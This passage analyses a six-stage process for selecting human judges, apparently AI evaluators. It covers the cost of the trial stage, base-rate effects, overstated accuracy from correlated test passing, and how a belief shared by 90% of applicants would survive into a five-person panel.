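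The trial is the most informative stage, but if the developer used it alone on all 1,000 applicants, 85 strong candidates and 90 others would pass, because most applicants are not strong candidates. At £1,500 per person for a week's work, it would also cost £1.5 million, instead of £189,000 for the 126 people who reach it here. The forecasting stage is the easiest to question, since nobody has shown that forecasting skill carries over to this work. Dropping it would save two months but double the number of people in the trial.

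The final figures probably make the process look more accurate than it is. They are calculated as if weaker candidates who pass one stage were no more likely than the rest of their group to pass the next, but those who pass several tests are likely to be the best of that group, or the best at taking tests. The process also rejects 67 of the 100 strong candidates. Letting people who narrowly fail try again with new items would recover some of them, but it would also admit more of the weaker candidates.

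Suppose that 90% of all applicants, strong and weak alike, share a false belief about how AI systems behave, and that no test item depends on it. None of the six stages will screen out the belief, so about 31 of the 34 new judges will hold it. If the developer draws five of them at random for a panel, there is about a 99% chance that most of the panel will be wrong on any question that depends on the belief.
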